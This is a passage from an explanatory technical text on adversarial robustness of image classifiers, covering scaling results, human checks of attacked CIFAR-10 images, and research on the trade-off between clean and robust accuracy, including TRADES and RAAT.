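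Their best network had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, which was a record in 2024. They trained it on 500 million samples, with one original CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Another network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on mixing in original images.

Larger networks also tend to be more robust on ImageNet. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by Singh and others, which found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack generally rose with network size.

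Further scaling is unlikely to help much on CIFAR-10. Even with perfect generated images, the fitted curve rises slowly and levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at around 90% too, and estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. Their best network used slightly more than 10²¹ operations.

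The predicted ceiling is much less certain than the slow progress towards it. The estimate extends the curve by a factor of about a billion beyond any experiment, and a small error in the fitted constants could move the ceiling by several points. All the networks also had the same basic design and were adversarially trained in the same way. A better method could have a different curve and a lower E.

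### Attacked images that fool people

Part of the remaining error may come from the test rather than the networks. Researchers usually assume that a change within the 8/255 budget doesn't change the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked version of every image and then the original. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

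The three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, on average, and did about 25% worse on them than on the originals. If they labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly too, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 was right on 44.12% of the 2,629 images, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers recognised the original class, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some showed no clearly visible object. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, an attack changed a picture of a horse so much that labellers no longer accepted the label "horse".

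Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is still well below human performance, but the gap is smaller than the one between its score and 100%.

The estimate for people is rough. All three were members of the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The three people misclassified more than a tenth of the original images in this set, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The close match between their 90.46% and the ceiling of about 90% could be a coincidence, because the ceiling comes from a long extrapolation. The evidence for invalid images is stronger because anyone can inspect them.

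Attacks seem to change what people see in an image mainly when the attacked network is already robust. Most faint patterns have little effect on such a network, so an attacker has to use the budget to make the image resemble another class. Bartoldson and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gaziv and others, in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs fooled people more easily if the attack had targeted a robust network. As networks improve, testing with a fixed budget may therefore become a less accurate way to measure whether they classify images as people do.

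### Very large training sets without adversarial training

Many modern image models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of photographs without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested whether such large datasets make models more robust. They compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an ImageNet photograph that it had classified correctly. The alterations included changes of colour, semi-transparent geometric patterns, noise, blur and changes of artistic style.

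On average, a tenfold increase in training data lowered the rate of successful attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4 points. But the larger models had usually seen more images, so some of the apparent benefit of data came from model size. With both factors fitted together, ten times more data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a model ten times larger. On that estimate, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the rate by about 2 points.

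The 36 models also differed in design, training method and data quality, so the effects of data quantity and model size are hard to separate. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images. Attacks succeeded against it 10.3% of the time. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web were almost as robust, which suggests that the selection of images can matter more than their number.

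None of these attacks used the input gradient or kept the perturbation small, so the results apply to visible alterations rather than to adversarial examples in the usual sense. Zimmerli and colleagues say future work should use gradient-based attacks to test whether the trends they found still hold.

They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images covered by geometric patterns. It became much better at recognising objects behind patterns of other shapes and sizes, but not behind patterns in colours it hadn't seen in training.

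## Does adversarial training improve or harm ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training also changes how a network classifies unperturbed images. Early results suggested that it might improve accuracy on these images, since a network that learns to ignore small, irrelevant changes has learned something true about the task. Accuracy on unperturbed images did rise slightly for handwritten digits, but it usually falls for photographs.

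### A small gain on handwritten digits

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with and without FGSM examples. Adversarial training reduced the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14%, but adversarial training reduced this to an average of 0.782% over five runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. That was the best published result for networks with no information about which pixels are neighbours, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

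The larger network's gain of about 36 images is harder to attribute to chance, but some of it may come from a change in when training stopped. The clean validation error had levelled off while the adversarial validation error was still changing, so the team used the adversarial error to decide how long to train.

### The cost on photographs

Four years later, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary training with PGD-based adversarial training at several ℓ∞ budgets. In the table, each network is attacked at the budget in its row.

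| Dataset and budget | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, ordinary training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 29.45% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% | 98.99% | 0.05% | 92.86% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 0.00% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
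| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

On CIFAR-10, even the smallest perturbation budget reduced clean accuracy, and the usual budget of 8/255 reduced it by 12.6 percentage points. Goodfellow's team had trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, so Tsipras's team tried that too. At 8/255, an equal mixture raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

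The effect also depended on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but the benefit shrank as they added images and eventually became a loss. They suggest that when data are scarce, adversarial examples work like any other extra training images. Stutz's team found that on-manifold adversarial examples also helped most when training images were few. Goodfellow's network may have gained from adversarial training even with all 60,000 MNIST images because, unlike a convolutional network, it had to learn the layout of the pixels from the data.

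### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argued that the drop in clean accuracy need not be a fault of the training method. They described a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which no classifier can have both very high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has many weak features, each normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean slightly above zero in class +1 and slightly below zero in class −1.

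Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. The sign of any one of them gives the right class only 62% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can move the average's mean from 0.3 to −0.3, which makes its sign right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, which has size 1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

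The attack needs a smaller change when there are more weak features. With 10,000 of them, means of 0.03 and −0.03 give the same clean accuracy, and changing each feature by 0.06 swaps the two means.

A cleverer combination of features doesn't help. After the attack, an input from class +1 with a correct strong feature looks just like a natural input from class −1 with a wrong one. In both, the strong feature is +1 and the weak features have means of −0.3. A classifier can't distinguish them, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Natural inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, while those with a correct one make up 95%. Each percentage point of clean error can therefore buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most

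δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

More data would not remove this conflict, whereas in the two-class model of Schmidt's team, a learner with enough examples can be both accurate and robust. The conflict depends on the assumption that the strong feature is sometimes wrong. If it were always right, a classifier could ignore the weak features without losing accuracy.

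Photographs may not satisfy that assumption, since people seem to recognise them accurately without relying on fragile patterns. Tsipras's team replied that networks may still get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, and would lose it under adversarial training. In a small test of this idea, they trained a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. Ordinary training on these few pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

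### Clean error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Boundary error is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly but that a perturbation within the attack budget can push across its decision boundary. With ordinary training, the wide CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team had a clean error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 91.7% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training raised the clean error to 12.7% and cut the boundary error to 41.5%.

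Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose label alternates in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no clean error, but an attacker can push every input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has clean and robust errors of 50%. This example is weaker than the one from Tsipras's team, because crossing a stripe changes the correct label, so the classifier that follows the stripes would be right to change its answer.

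Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error. If p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, TRADES minimises the average of

J(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max over allowed δ of D(p(x + δ), p(x)),

where D measures the difference between two lists of probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the network's answer within the budget, whether or not the answer was right, so it needs no label. Mądry's objective instead compares the answer on the perturbed image with the correct label. TRADES searches for δ with PGD, starting from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because D has a gradient of zero at the image itself.

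As an example, suppose a network with two classes gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The ordinary loss is 0.11. If D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how two distributions differ, the second term is

0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

when 1/λ = 1, and 1.87 when 1/λ = 6. A designer can therefore choose how much clean accuracy to give up by changing λ. The table shows the effect on a CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.031, tested with 20-step PGD.

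| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As 1/λ increased, each point of robust accuracy gained came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5.3. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, which Zhang's team attributes to the easier task.

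For two classes, Zhang's team proved that a loss of the form used in TRADES limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible clean error. The version for more classes is a heuristic extension. Rice's team later showed that much of TRADES's apparent advantage over ordinary PGD training came from early stopping.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

The conflict in these examples arises because the classes overlap or touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image classes neither overlap nor touch. They defined a dataset as r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They proved that for any such dataset, some classifier is perfectly accurate under every perturbation of size up to r.

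Their proof uses a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class, where the distance to a class is the distance to its closest possible member. An input's distance to its own class is zero, and its distance to every other class is at least 2r. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the input's own class is still at least as close as any other. The classifier's scores also change slowly near the data, which suggests that a smooth function can be both accurate and robust.

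On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and every test image was at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. A budget of 8/255 requires a separation of only 0.063. MNIST and a subset of ImageNet also met the separation requirement. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, met it after the team removed three problematic images out of 73,257.

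This test is easy to pass under the ℓ∞ norm, because two CIFAR images are far enough apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by more than 16 brightness levels. Photographs of different things almost always differ by that much in at least one value.

A finite dataset can also pass when no accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the task with 100 weak features. To pass for a budget of 0.6, any two examples from different classes must differ by at least 1.2 in some feature. The chance that a given pair fails is about 1 in 10²⁶, so the whole sample would almost certainly pass. Yet a classifier with 99% clean accuracy on that task can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They infer that close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets.

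Their result makes it harder to call the trade-off inevitable on these benchmarks, since a suitable classifier exists for the images that researchers use. Yang's team also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such a classifier. Finding one by training is harder. The team attributes this to training methods that don't make the network smooth enough or don't generalise well to new images. On two datasets, they combined robust training with dropout, which switches off random units during training. This narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy for TRADES and improved both clean and robust test accuracy.

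### When correct examples mislead

With limited data, adversarial training can raise clean error even if an accurate and robust classifier exists. Raghunathan and others studied this case in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

A small regression problem shows how a correct training example can increase error on ordinary inputs. The correct output is always x₁, and a linear learner predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, using the smallest weights that fit its data. Both weights start at zero. Training on the input (1, 1) with output 1 changes them to 0.5 and 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero in natural inputs, with variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The error rises because the learner now relies on x₂, which varies widely in natural inputs and has no effect on the output. Perturbed training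 images could mislead a network in the same way.

Unlabelled inputs can correct this mistake because they show how much x₂ varies. Suppose the learner considers all the weights that fit the example and picks those that change its earlier predictions on natural inputs the least. These weights are about 0.91 and 0.09, and the error falls to 0.09.

Robust self-training applies this idea to networks. A designer trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to label many unlabelled ones, and then trains a second network on both sets. In the version that builds on TRADES, the second network must match the first one's answers on the additional images, even when an attacker perturbs those images. This can help only if the first network is accurate and an accurate, robust classifier exists. No such classifier exists in the task with one imperfect strong feature, so no amount of unlabelled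 data would be enough there.

### Adversarial examples as an aid to accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), Xie and colleagues used adversarial examples to improve ImageNet accuracy. They traced the usual loss of accuracy to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal numbers using their average and spread over a batch of images. Clean and adversarial images produce different averages. If a unit averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, a shared average of 2 is wrong for both.

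Xie's team kept separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images while sharing the rest of the network, and accuracy on clean images rose. Adversarial examples can therefore be used in training without harming clean accuracy on photographs. But the network classifies test images with the statistics for clean images, so the method is suitable only if nobody has attacked them. It doesn't provide a single classifier that is both more accurate and robust.

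### How far does a robust boundary move?

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) measured the loss of accuracy as a distance between two classifiers: the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, and the classifier with the lowest possible robust error at a budget of ε. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is the furthest that any point in either classifier's region for a class lies from the other classifier's region for that class. They proved that it is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. Dividing the budget by 100 would therefore divide the bound by 10 in the first case and by 100 in the second.

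An earlier limit by two of the same researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. Halving that limit for CIFAR images would have required dividing the budget ε by 2³⁰⁷⁴.

The proof covers two classes and any classifier, and assumes that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other as an input moves away from the Bayes boundary. Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier conflicts among simple classifiers, and describe the example from Tsipras's team as one for linear classifiers, but the Tsipras theorem covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris's team describes what happens as the budget shrinks, whereas the earlier conflict begins once the budget is large enough to reverse the weak features.

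The guarantee may be uninformative for photographs. When the boundary is smooth, the constant grows in proportion to d. For CIFAR images, d × ε is about 96 at the usual budget, but no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the limit is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01. The finite-data version needs a number of examples that grows as ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3, which is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ for CIFAR images, ignoring constant factors. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy, because many inputs may lie near the boundary.

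### The measured cost in 2026

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (2026) makes this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. It matches each network with an ordinarily trained one of the same design, or of a related design for the roughly half where it found no published accuracy for the exact one. The gaps in the table are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

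| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Gap, all matches | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The exact matches are more reliable, especially for CIFAR-100. *VanillaBench* lists the most robust CIFAR-100 network at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its substitute match. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the same accuracy listed for the substitute design on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of another common design scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the baseline is probably a mistake, and the average gap of 17.47 points is probably too large. The exact-match figure for CIFAR-100 comes from only ten networks.

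Even exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The baseline accuracies come from different sources with different training procedures, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ group used extra data, which can raise clean accuracy and hide part of the loss from adversarial training. Even so, no robust network's clean accuracy exceeds its matched baseline's by more than 0.4 points.

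Robust networks can also be accurate on clean images. The ten with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm average 93.65% on clean images, about six points above the average for the whole group. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Better designs, larger networks and more data can improve both clean and robust accuracy. The trade-off appears when a designer keeps the network and data fixed and trains for more robustness, as in the TRADES experiments.

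Some recent methods try to improve both clean accuracy and robustness without extra data. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. Training with weaker perturbations on these images hardly changed the network's final robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on the other images sharply reduced robustness. The team concluded that training with full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary makes the boundary more complicated without making the network more robust.

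Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for those images. It also makes two altered (for example, cropped) copies of each training image, attacks both and blends the results. The network's output on this blend is trained to match the same blend of its outputs on the unattacked copies, to encourage its output to change gradually between them.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small network, RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack. PGD training reached 82.92% and 46.74%, and TRADES 79.67% and 47.62%. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, RAAT's clean accuracy was 59.89%, slightly below PGD training's 59.95%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack was half a point higher. Wang and colleagues compare RAAT only with other robust methods. *VanillaBench* reports 93.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet-18, more than nine points above RAAT.
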